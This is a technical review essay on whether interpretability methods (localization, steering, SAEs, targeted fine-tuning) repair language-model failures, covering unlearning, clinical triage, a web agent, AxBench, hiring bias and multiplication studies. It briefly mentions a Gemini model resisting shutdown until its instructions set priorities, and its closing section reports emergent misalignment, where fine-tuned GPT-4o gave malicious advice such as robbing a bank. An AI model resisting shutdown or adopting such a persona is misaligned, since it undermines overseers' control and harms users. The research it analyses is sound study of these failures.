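If an edit works almost anywhere, its location can matter only for something the usual scores don't measure. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether edits still hold when the same question is asked in a different format. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and many of the facts were about which sport an athlete plays.

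Guo and colleagues compared two kinds of localization. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing, ranks components by their effect on the final answer. The researchers say it tends to pick out later components that extract the sport from the model's representation of the athlete and turn it into a word. Fact-lookup localization targets the earlier MLP blocks that add the sport to that representation. To find these blocks, they trained probes to read the sport at each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B.

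They then fine-tuned only the chosen components, training the same number of weights whether the components were chosen by output tracing, by fact lookup or at random. For comparison, they also fine-tuned all the MLP blocks and the whole model. The table shows the results of training models to forget which athletes play basketball. The middle columns give the share of questions that still got the old answer, so lower is better. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

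| Weights trained | Old answer, original prompt | Old answer, multiple choice | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |

The multiple-choice results show that attribution patching blocked one way for the model to reach the answer but left the information in place. Testing only the original prompt would have suggested that the method had worked perfectly.

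The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is much closer. Training the whole model left 19.6% of the old answers, while guessing among the four sports would give 25%. The fact-lookup edits improved on whole-model training by less than 9 percentage points and did slightly less damage to general knowledge. Their advantage was larger when Guo and colleagues gave individual athletes a new sport. Only the fact-lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they led the other methods by more than 40%. When they replaced one whole sport with golf, most methods did about equally well.

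In another test, the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and checked whether the answers for the other half came back. Up to 63% of those answers came back after output tracing, compared with about 20% after fact lookup. But fine-tuning the whole model, or even randomly chosen components, was competitive with fact lookup. The test is therefore stronger evidence of the harm done by output tracing than of the value of finding the right mechanism.

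The two studies are compatible, although Guo and colleagues present theirs as a reply to Hase and colleagues. Both found causal tracing a poor guide to editing. Hase and colleagues tested whether differences between facts predict where each edit will work, and even their paraphrases were sentences for the model to complete. Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for a whole group of facts, trained far more weights, and changed the format of the question. Their result suggests that knowing where information enters the network helps when a repair has to hold across formats.

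Neither study repaired an error. The researchers mostly replaced or removed correct answers, because known facts are convenient to locate. A model that misses an emergency may not contain any single wrong item to overwrite.

### Missed hazards in clinical triage

Basu and colleagues tried to repair real errors in two models. Steerling-8B passes part of its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts, which a user can turn up or down. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is an ordinary language model. Steerling detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%), and Qwen detected 65 (45%). Yet a probe at layer 23 of Qwen separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers call this mismatch a knowledge-action gap, and they tested whether four methods could close it.

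The table gives the results. The counts for Steerling cover only the cases that a physician wrote for the study.

| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Caught hazards broken | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts turned off | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | 26 fixed, 29 broken |
| Steerling: concepts set to a high level seen in caught cases | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) | None reported |
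| Qwen: twenty SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 fixed, 0 broken |
| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) | None reported |
| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | None reported |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | 7 fixed, 7 broken |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) | Not completed |

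Switching off the concepts most associated with hazards worked better than any other attempt to turn Steerling's concepts up or down. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that these concepts carry the warning. Basu and colleagues explain that 99.92% of the concept activations were below 0.01, so this part of the network contributed very little.

The Steerling results also show little about repair because the model had hardly any skill at the task. It flagged 35% of the hazards but also 30% of the benign cases, which is close to guessing. On the physician's cases, it caught 36% of the hazards. Answering those cases again at random, with the same rate of flagging, would have corrected about 36% of its misses and undone about 64% of its correct detections. Steering with random concepts corrected 31% of the misses and undid 62% of the correct detections.

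Qwen is the better test. To choose a layer, Basu and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activations at any layer into a ranking of possible next words. Words such as "emergency" and "911" ranked very low throughout, even in cases that Qwen went on to catch. This is unsurprising because they looked at the end of the prompt, where the next word only has to begin a reply. The gap in rank between caught and missed hazards was largest at layer 22, so they steered there. For the other direction, they used layer 23, where the probe had done best.

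At strength 1, neither direction produced a net gain, and the layer-23 direction did no better than a random one. At strength 5, the layer-23 direction produced a net gain of 10 cases, while a random one produced a net loss of 6, so the layer-23 direction seems to have some effect of its own. It did best at strength 10, but the team ran out of computing time before running the random control there. Even at that strength, it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

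### What the triage study can and can't show

The headline gap of 53 percentage points is the probe's AUROC minus Qwen's 45% detection rate, but these are different quantities. Accuracy can be calculated for both the probe and Qwen. The probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly, and Qwen answered 281 of them (70%) correctly.

Part of the remaining gap comes from how the study scored Qwen's answers. A program searched them for phrases such as "call your doctor". But the prompt said the message came from a care coordinator, so Qwen often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program counted as a miss. With a better list of phrases, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 0.451 to 0.729, and missed hazards fell from 79 to 39.

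Basu and colleagues say this does not bias their estimates of steering's effect, because the same program scored the answers before and after. But they computed the steering directions by comparing "caught" hazards with "missed" ones. If about half the misses were good advice in different words, the directions partly represent a difference in wording. Qwen could then have made some of the 19 corrections by changing "the patient's provider" to "your doctor".

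The probe's score has a different weakness. The physician wrote 200 of the cases, 132 hazards and 68 benign. The other 200 were real patient messages, only 12 hazards and 188 benign. A classifier could therefore do well by telling the two sources apart, without recognising any hazard. If it rated every physician-written case as more hazardous than every real message, it would rank about 83% of hazard–benign pairs correctly, counting each tie as half.

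| Hazard | Benign case | Number of pairs | Credit for knowing only the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's | Real message | 132 × 188 = 24,816 | Full |
| Physician's | Physician's | 132 × 68 = 8,976 | Half |
| Real message | Real message | 12 × 188 = 2,256 | Half |
| Real message | Physician's | 12 × 68 = 816 | None |

The total credit is 24,816 + 4,488 + 1,128 = 30,432 out of 36,864 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

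Basu and colleagues report the probe's AUROC only for all 400 cases together, not within each source, but the same counts limit how much the sources can explain. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked about 1.8% of the pairs wrongly, or roughly 660. Even if all 660 were among the 8,976 pairs of physician-written cases, the probe would still have ranked more than 92% of those pairs correctly, so it must have learned something besides the source. For the real messages, which a hospital would care about most, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 70%.

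The probe may have learned something simple. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at layer 0, the earliest layer tested, which suggests that the words in a message are nearly enough to classify it. Basu and colleagues did not compare the probe with a classifier that reads only those words. Without that comparison, saying that the model "knows" about a hazard and fails to act is an overstatement, because the activations may just record that a message mentions chest pain.

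The SAE result is the least informative of the four. Basu and colleagues trained the SAE on only 62,662 activations, all from the same 400 cases. An average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, so it was barely sparse. Steering with it also changed no output at all, even with random features or with the hazard features at double strength, which is strange. Basu and colleagues think that later layers compensated. But an SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, and substituting it for the original activations usually disturbs a model at least a little. The change may never have reached the rest of the network. Checking the activations in the next layer would settle this.

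The study also doesn't report how steering affected benign cases. Steering along the best direction led Qwen to catch 15 more hazards, but 15 new false alarms would have cancelled that gain in total correct answers. That is 7% of the 216 benign cases Qwen had classified correctly. A direction that makes Qwen more likely to recommend urgent care could easily cause that many.

The study also can't show whether an ordinary fix would have done better, because Basu and colleagues did no fine-tuning and tried a safety-minded prompt only on Steerling, the model with hardly any skill at the task. They give this prompt's fix rate only as a bar in a chart and don't report its break rate. The study is fair evidence that adding a single averaged direction leaves most of Qwen's recorded misses in place, but it can't show that the misses are hard to repair.

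### A web agent that invents page elements

In the triage study, researchers could read information from a model but mostly failed to use it for a repair. By contrast, in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) could correct most errors of one kind but could not identify which components caused them.

They used the same Qwen model as an agent on live websites. At each step, a program listed the actions available on the page, such as clicking a link, and the model had to choose one. Of the 2,071 actions it chose in 300 episodes, 32.6% were not on the list. In one episode, the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website. The model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked a link marked "Shop". Invented actions often involved words such as "Search", "Explore" or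 "Find", as if the model were following a plan regardless of what the page allowed.

To find the components responsible, Aghzal and colleagues disturbed one component at a time in steps where the model had chosen a valid action. They multiplied the output of an MLP block by ten or added noise to an attention head. Some of these changes produced invalid actions, but the actions looked like nonsense strings rather than plausible buttons. Checking the type of error is useful because a component that can break an answer when disturbed does not necessarily cause the natural error.

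They then changed several components together. In the best of more than forty combinations, they tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLP blocks in layers 22 to 24. This fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Changing the ten heads with the largest individual effects worked less well, even when they also changed MLP blocks.

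Steering worked much better. Aghzal and colleagues trained probes to tell invented actions from valid ones, then steered the model in the direction that a probe associated with valid actions. The best of thirty combinations of position, layer and strength fixed 85.4% of the invented actions and broke 7.0% of the valid ones. The test was probably small. Every fix rate they report for the original format matches a whole number of cases out of 41, which would make this result 35 out of 41. They also don't report a control that steered the model in a random direction.

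The effect depended partly on the format of the prompt. The original prompt listed the actions in JSON, a format for structured data. When Aghzal and colleagues used a numbered list instead, the same direction fixed only 58.1% of the invented actions and still broke 7.0% of the valid ones. The direction therefore seems to contain information about the list's format as well as about invented actions.

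The break-even rule shows how much each intervention would help. The last column assumes that 32.6% of actions are invented, but the share may differ with the numbered list.

| Intervention | Fixed | Broken | Break-even error rate | Net gain per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best set of components | 8.9% | 2.4% | 21% | +13 |
| Steering, original format | 85.4% | 7.0% | 7.6% | +231 |
| Steering, numbered list | 58.1% | 7.0% | 11% | +142 |

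Steering would greatly improve this agent. But for a better agent that invents only 5% of its actions, steering with the same success and error rates would fix 43 actions per thousand and break about 66.

But detecting this failure doesn't require looking inside the model. An invented action is one that is not on the list, so the program that wrote the list can catch every invented action by checking each proposal against it. The program can then prompt the model to choose again. Valid actions go through unchanged, so the break rate is zero. If the second attempt succeeded 71% of the time, this method would match the net gain from steering. The program could also restrict the model's answer to the number of a listed action, which would prevent it from inventing one.

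Steering might still be useful in that second attempt. If the program steered the model only after catching an invented action, the 85.4% fix rate would give a gain of 278 actions per thousand instead of 231, because steering would no longer change valid actions. It is unclear whether this would work better than telling the model that the action is not on the list. The original prompt already included a ban on unlisted actions in capital letters, so a general warning was not enough. Aghzal and colleagues did not test another prompt or fine-tuning.

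Aghzal and colleagues counted an error as fixed when the steered action was on the list of valid actions, whether or not it helped with the task. By this measure, an agent that clicked the first link on every page would get a perfect score. To show that steering repairs the agent, they would need to measure how many tasks it completes.

Unlike the comparison, the probe can give a warning before the model has written anything, and its AUROC at that point was 0.80. For this agent, an early warning saves only a sentence and one short action, which the program can check before carrying it out. It would be more valuable for an agent whose possible actions nobody can list, such as one that writes its own commands. But Aghzal and colleagues needed a list of possible actions to label the probe's training examples. Someone would still have to show that the probe works without one, and its poor results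 with a different list format give some reason for doubt.

The failure was also hard to explain because the information the model used came from different places in different cases. Corrupting the list of actions often changed what the model did, which suggests that the list matters. But in about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same page element and could copy it from its record of past actions, so no single location could explain every case. Aghzal and colleagues also tried a ready-made SAE for this model, although Basu and colleagues had reported that none was available. Only 64 of its 131,072 features were active at a time, but the features that best separated invented from valid actions had no clear connection with the behaviour.

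### When a location guides a repair

Locating a failure helps to repair it if changing the network there works better than changing it elsewhere. Researchers can test this by applying the same repair method to different parts of the network. Of these four studies, the one by Guo and colleagues came closest to this test. It trained the located layers, random components and the whole model with the same kind of data, but its largest gains came from changing answers that had been correct.

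At the hospital, the researcher could use the colleague's fifty messages to train three copies of the model, changing only the located layers in the first, the same number of randomly chosen layers in the second, and all the layers in the third. If the copies did equally well on new messages, knowing the location would not yet have helped with the repair. The researcher should then repeat the test with the online form and its numbered boxes.

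Repairing the located layers is most likely to work better than the alternatives when the error begins in those layers, all the failures pass through them, and the repair has to hold in several formats. Guo and colleagues' athlete case met these conditions, since the model seemed to look up every athlete's sport in the same early layers. The web agent case did not, because the information behind the agent's choices came from different parts of the prompt. The agent's errors were also exactly defined, so a few lines of ordinary code could catch them all.

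Researchers can check some of this before starting months of tracing. They can patch a small sample of failures and see whether the same layers matter in most of them. If the layers vary from case to case, a local edit will probably miss many failures. If the layers are mostly the same, researchers still need to find out whether those layers produce the error or only pass it on. Causal tracing can't show this by itself, because it gives a high score to any layer that carries the information. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the point where the information first appeared. A researcher at the hospital could do the same by comparing probe results at each layer between urgent messages the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

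## Whether internal interventions beat prompting and fine-tuning

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so a hospital could switch it on for one message and off for the next. In the triage and web-agent studies, steering corrected some errors, but neither team compared it properly with prompting or tried fine-tuning. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods on the simpler task of getting a model to bring a chosen subject into its answers.

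### The AxBench comparison

Wu and colleagues worked with two layers in each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or code with syntax errors, from published lists of SAE feature labels. They gathered 144 training examples per concept. Half were answers that another language model had written to include the concept, and half were ordinary answers without it.

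Each method had to get the concept into the model's answers to everyday instructions. A language model acted as judge and gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: how well it included the concept (*c*), how well it followed the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it was (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*),

and it is zero if any of the three is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the same scoring and printed some examples. They steered a model towards alcohol and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. It gave the right answer, then warned against drinking too much. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A model steered towards China was asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and described the sights of Beijing. It got 2 for the concept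 but 0 for the instruction, and therefore 0 overall.

Steering needs a suitable strength, so Wu and colleagues tried fourteen strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others. They did not tune the prompts this way. For each concept, they used a single prompt that another language model wrote from the concept's description.

| Method | What it changes | Mean score (0–2) |
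|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a small trained adjustment | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one direction trained to detect and produce the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Activations, along the simplest kind of steering direction | 0.239 |
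| SAE | Activations, along the direction of one labelled feature | 0.165 |
| Probe | Activations, along the direction a probe uses to detect the concept | 0.098 |

The figure for full fine-tuning covers only twenty concepts and the smaller model. Prompting won by a wide margin, even though the steering methods had fourteen attempts at each concept. Its lead was also larger on the larger model. Prompting's score rose from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a larger model probably follows instructions better, which helps prompting but not steering.

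The probe ranked near the top at detecting concepts, with an AUROC of 0.940, but near the bottom at producing them, so a direction that detects a concept well can be nearly useless for making a model produce it.

Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it changes activations, and it did better than LoRA. So working on activations doesn't fully explain why some methods did badly. Most of those methods add a direction that describes the concept and is meant to produce it, whereas LoReFT and ReFT-r1 learn from the answers the researchers want. Training a direction isn't enough by itself, though, because another trained vector came last, at 0.026.

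An earlier comparison, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), had a similar result. It measured how coherent a model's text remained as interventions got the model to discuss a given topic more often. Every interpretability method did worse than simply telling the model to talk about the topic, though the trade-off had looked reasonable without that baseline. At very high strengths, all the interpretability methods made the model repeat itself. Wu and colleagues similarly found that stronger steering made every method worse at following the original instruction.

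### SAE features chosen with labelled data

Jørgensen and Hansen thought AxBench had underrated SAEs, partly because of its feature labels, which a language model had written. Wu and colleagues admit that such labels lean towards single words and miss broader ideas. Steering with a mislabelled feature will fail however good the SAE is.

They instead used tags, such as "baseball", that people had attached to posts on eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums. For every feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They scored the predictions with a measure that penalises both missed posts and false matches, adjusted so that rare tags could be compared with common ones. They dropped tags with fewer than fifty posts and features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output,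 then kept the fifty best matches. To find the right strength for each, they generated 400 answers.

On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They still scored below prompting, so the claim in the paper's full title that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines" doesn't hold for prompting, the simplest baseline. On Llama-3.1-8B, Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer well with SAEs.

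The comparison with LoRA is also weaker than it looks, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench, where it was trained on different concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, possibly because simple tags are easier for the model to process. LoRA might also have scored higher if it had been trained on the new labels.

Wu and colleagues had already used labelled data to pick, for each concept, the SAE feature that best separated the 144 examples, but the score was 0.157, no better than before. Another difference, which may matter more, is that Jørgensen and Hansen could discard any tag that had no good feature. A hospital has to repair its model's failure even if the SAE has no feature for it.

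The labels supplied very little information, which is a reason to count this as interpretability rather than supervised training by another route. Choosing one feature from about 131,000 takes 17 bits, or 17 yes-or-no answers (2¹⁷ = 131,072), and setting the strength takes a few more. LoRA, by contrast, uses its labels to adjust many thousands of weights. Seventeen bits are too few to build a direction that makes a model write about baseball, so the SAE must have already found that direction without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that removing the filter for influence on the output made little difference. Features chosen only because they were active on the right posts usually had the right effect when strengthened. This is a correct prediction about the inside of the model, which a post-hoc story doesn't provide.

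Steering needs labelled data, as fine-tuning does, and at best fixes failures about as well. Jørgensen and Hansen call it "*controlled* damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train a steering vector on the desired answers and learn its strength at the same time, which avoids generating hundreds of answers to find a good strength. They add the vector to only a few tokens of the prompt and do not intervene while the model writes its answer. On AxBench, this worked better than adding a vector to the whole text, and it better balanced preserving the model's general abilities with resisting attempts to suppress the concept. However, an improvement over other steering vectors does not by itself close the gap with prompting. A vector trained on examples of good answers is also closer to a very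 small fine-tune than to an explanation of why the model failed.

### Hiring decisions that ignore the prompt

AxBench suits prompting because instructions like "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" are easy to write and easy for a model to follow. An employer can write "ignore race" just as easily, but the model may not follow that instruction.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models 111 real résumés for jobs in information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. They varied the names and pronouns on each résumé to suggest different races and genders. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to more than 200 words on fair hiring. With nothing else in the prompt, the warnings seemed to work. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer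 might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page.

The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the interview rates of Black and White candidates, averaged over the four warnings. A plus sign means the model favoured Black candidates. The last column shows the effect of the internal edit on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

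| Model | Simple prompt | Company details added | Details and internal edit | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | +0.5 | +2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.5 | +3.8 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | +10.3 | +0.2 | −3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +1.9 | +11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when given the same company details. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text did not remove the bias. The models' written reasoning did not reveal it either. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

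To make the edit, they averaged a model's activations over short invented scenarios that differed in the person's race, and took the difference between the two averages. After some rescaling, this gives a direction *u* at each layer. They also found the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction. While the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces each activation *v* with

*v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*,

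where *v*·*u* measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that this value averages 6 for one group and 2 for the other. The midpoint is 4, and the edit sets the value to 4 for everyone. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, at every layer and every token. Setting the value to zero instead had severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

The edit still worked on material unlike the scenarios used to derive it. In one test, the résumés gave no names and listed only membership in the alumni network of a historically Black or mainly White college. The gap between the two groups reached 7.6 points in the worst model without the edit and was at most 2.1 points with it. This is good evidence that the direction represents something about race in general, not just first names.

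Karvonen and Marks report that the edit always kept bias below 2.5%, but this is true only after averaging over the four warnings, where a gap in one direction can cancel a gap in the other. With one of the warnings, the edited Gemma-3 12B still interviewed women 5.4 points more often than men, or 12 more out of 222. Averaging could also understate how well prompting works, since an employer would use the best warning. But even the best warning left a racial gap of 7.2 points in Gemma-3 12B and 4.1 points in Mistral.

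The edit's effect on the interview rates themselves is more troubling. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B had selected about 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Removing only the influence of race should have brought both rates somewhere in between, but after the edit the model selected 67% of each group. Mistral went the other way and selected about 33% of both groups, close to its earlier rate for White candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to correcting bias, but that can't explain a rate higher than either group had before. In another test, the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Gemma-3 12B exceeded that limit even before the edit, selecting about 59%, and became less selective afterwards, selecting 74%.

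Karvonen and Marks showed that an internal edit can beat several reasonable prompts on a real failure. They did not compare the edit with fine-tuning, although they mention that targeted training might reduce the bias. They also left out the most ordinary fix, deleting names and pronouns before giving the model the résumé. This would have closed the gap in the main experiment by making the versions of each résumé identical. It wouldn't have worked for colleges, which belong on a résumé.

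### SAEs for choosing layers in a maths model

A third way to use an explanation is to guide fine-tuning. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, tried this on Gemma-3-4B, which solved only 29.6% of a set of 540 number theory problems. Their method edits the weights once and doesn't intervene while the model runs.

They trained LoRA on 3,865 number theory problems, recorded how it changed the weights, and used SAEs to decide which layers to apply the change to. They scored each SAE feature by dividing its average activation on number theory by its average activation on other subjects, and gave each layer the score of its highest-scoring feature. Fourteen of the 34 layers scored at least 4, and they applied the change only to those, at 0.8 times its original size. Another version used the same layers but applied only the part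 of the change that lay along the relevant SAE features.

| Version | Number theory problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 29.6% |
| LoRA change in all 34 layers | 30.0% |
| Chosen layers, change filtered through SAE features | 33.9% |
| Chosen layers, whole change | 39.4% |

The whole change in the chosen layers also produced significant gains in four of the six other branches of mathematics that Lei and colleagues tested, and harmed none. They conclude that an SAE is good for finding where to edit but bad for making the edit. They argue that SAE features describe directions in activations, while a change to the weights alters how the model computes those activations, so filtering the weight change through SAE features discards most of it.

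The SAE filter kept only about 2% of the change's size, so the comparison was between a large edit and a tiny one. To match the size of the whole change, the filtered version would have needed a multiplier of about 38, but its best reported result came at 0.7. Without a test at equal size, we can't tell whether the SAE kept the wrong part of the change or just too little of it.

The stethoscope also has problems. If the score finds the layers that matter, the highest-scoring layers should matter most. Yet when Lei and colleagues raised the threshold from 4 to 4.5, which removed the lowest-scoring of the chosen layers, the gain on number theory nearly vanished. Removing layers 30 to 32, which were among the most specialised, did very little harm. A hand-picked block of eleven layers from the middle of the network also gave a significant gain on number theory.

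The baseline is also weak. Training on thousands of number theory problems gained only 0.4 percentage points, which suggests that the training was flawed, perhaps because it was too long or too aggressive. If so, leaving out half the layers may have helped mostly by undoing some of the damage. The result is still useful to anyone with a disappointing LoRA run, but it comes from one model and unreleased code, and a better LoRA run might have made the SAE unnecessary.

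### What decides which method wins

Prompting is hard to beat when someone can describe the desired behaviour and the model can already do it. Both conditions hold for nearly everything in AxBench, and they held for the Gemini model that resisted shutdown until its instructions specified which order took priority. Triage meets the first condition, since "flag every emergency" is easy to write, but the model may not recognise the emergency.

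Other text in the model's input can also weaken a prompt's effect. In the hiring study, adding a page about company culture was enough to make the same warnings fail. The web agent broke its ban on unlisted actions about a third of the time, even though the ban was in capital letters. An internal edit has an advantage here because it isn't an instruction that other text can contradict. Developers can find out whether they need that advantage by testing their prompt with realistic text around it, since Karvonen and Marks show that a short, clean test can be misleading.

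The type of failure determines what labels an intervention needs. To remove the influence of race, Karvonen and Marks needed texts that differed in race, which a language model can write in any quantity, but no examples of correct hiring decisions. This approach works whenever a model's output depends on something it shouldn't and the developers know what that is. When the output fails to reflect something it should, there is no unwanted influence to remove, and somebody has to supply examples of right and wrong answers. Those examples also make fine-tuning possible. This difference between the two types of failure may partly explain why steering did so much better on hiring than on missed hazards. Removing an influence also requires a correct diagnosis. If the hospital's researcher had removed a direction for politeness, the model would have continued to miss emergencies mentioned late in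 a message, because politeness was not the cause.

Cost depends on how often people use the model. A prompt costs nothing to develop but adds its words to every query, which is trivial for one sentence and less so for 200 words on every résumé. A change made once, in training or by editing the weights, adds nothing per query, and steering adds only a little arithmetic. Lei and colleagues put the cost of their LoRA run at about $16. All their experiments together took about 350 hours of computing, or about $1,400 at the same rate, but most of that went on comparing settings, which others need not repeat. SAEs are expensive to train. A public set for Google's Gemma 2 models took about 15% as much computing as training the 9B model, so using an SAE for a single repair makes sense only when someone else has already trained one.

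Side effects can reverse a ranking based on the target behaviour alone, and the usual tests may not catch them. Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on MMLU, which would worry most developers, but it also began to interview many more people, which MMLU can't detect. Mistral's MMLU score barely changed, and it interviewed fewer people. At the hospital, an edit that stopped the model from missing emergencies could also lead it to mark two-thirds of all messages urgent. The nurses would notice within a day, but the problem wouldn't show up on a benchmark of general knowledge.

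## Whether knowing the mechanism leads to better training

Lei and colleagues used SAEs only to choose which layers of a maths model to change, then changed them with ordinary fine-tuning. An explanation could shape training more directly by showing what a model failed to learn, so that developers could change the data or the training objective. To be useful, the explanation would have to lead to better changes than developers make without looking inside the model.

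### A running sum for multiplication

Small language models are bad at multiplication. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer model on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, written with the units digit first. It got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole answers. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 didn't help, and neither did using a twelve-layer model. But the same two-layer model reached 100% when trained with implicit chain-of-thought. This method starts with all the working written out and removes more of it on each pass, until the model has to answer without it.

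Bai and colleagues compared the two models to find out what the failing one lacked. In long multiplication, each column of the answer has a running sum, which is the total of the digit products that belong in that column plus the carry from the column before. The last digit of the running sum goes into the answer, and the rest carries over. For 47 × 86 = 4,042, the steps are:

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
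|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The running sum contains everything a model needs from the earlier columns. Probes could read it much more accurately from the successful model's activations than from the failing model's. In the successful model, first-layer attention heads combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text. Second-layer heads then collected the results needed for the current column. The failing model learned the first three digits of the answer and the last one, but never learned the four in between.

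Bai and colleagues then trained a new model with an extra goal. They attached a simple predictor to two attention heads in the second layer and penalised its errors in predicting the running sum for each column:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × (average squared error in the running sum),

where *λ* sets how much the extra goal counts. This model got 99% of the products right without ever seeing the working written out.

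The result supports the diagnosis, because supplying the missing running sum fixed the failure. It is weaker evidence that looking inside the model helped. The running sum comes from school arithmetic, and Bai and colleagues derive it before they examine any activations. The extra loss doesn't use their findings about how the successful model stores and collects digit products, and someone who had noticed only that the middle digits were wrong could have proposed it. The probes did add evidence that the failing model lacked the running sum. A control with a different extra target, such as the digit products without the carries, would have shown whether the model needed the running sum in particular or just more guidance on each column.

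Ordinary training methods have done just as well. Implicit chain-of-thought solved the problem before anyone examined the model trained with it. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, reports that another team raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining training techniques. Such techniques include reversing the order of the answer's digits, adding layers, starting with shorter problems and balancing the data. Bai and colleagues themselves cite a model with 2 billion weights that reached 95% accuracy after plain fine-tuning.

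Wei also disputes the explanation given by Bai and colleagues, who blame the difficulty of learning to combine digits that are far apart in the text. Wei replies that the digits are far apart only because the numbers are written in a line, and shows that another type of network can multiply using only neighbouring cells of a grid. The grid makes the task easier because it already contains every digit product, and Wei accepts that a transformer reading a line of digits faces this difficulty. But the two diagnoses lead to different repairs, adding a loss in Bai's case and changing the layout and the network in Wei's.

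Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their loss works only for multiplication, and they hope someone will find a general way to help models learn such connections. A general method would be a much stronger argument for their approach, because few tasks have a known formula for the quantity the model is missing.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and found that it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

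To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's activity on 44 test questions before and after the bad fine-tuning, and selected the thousand features whose activity increased most. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest feature was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules. Adding this "toxic persona" direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

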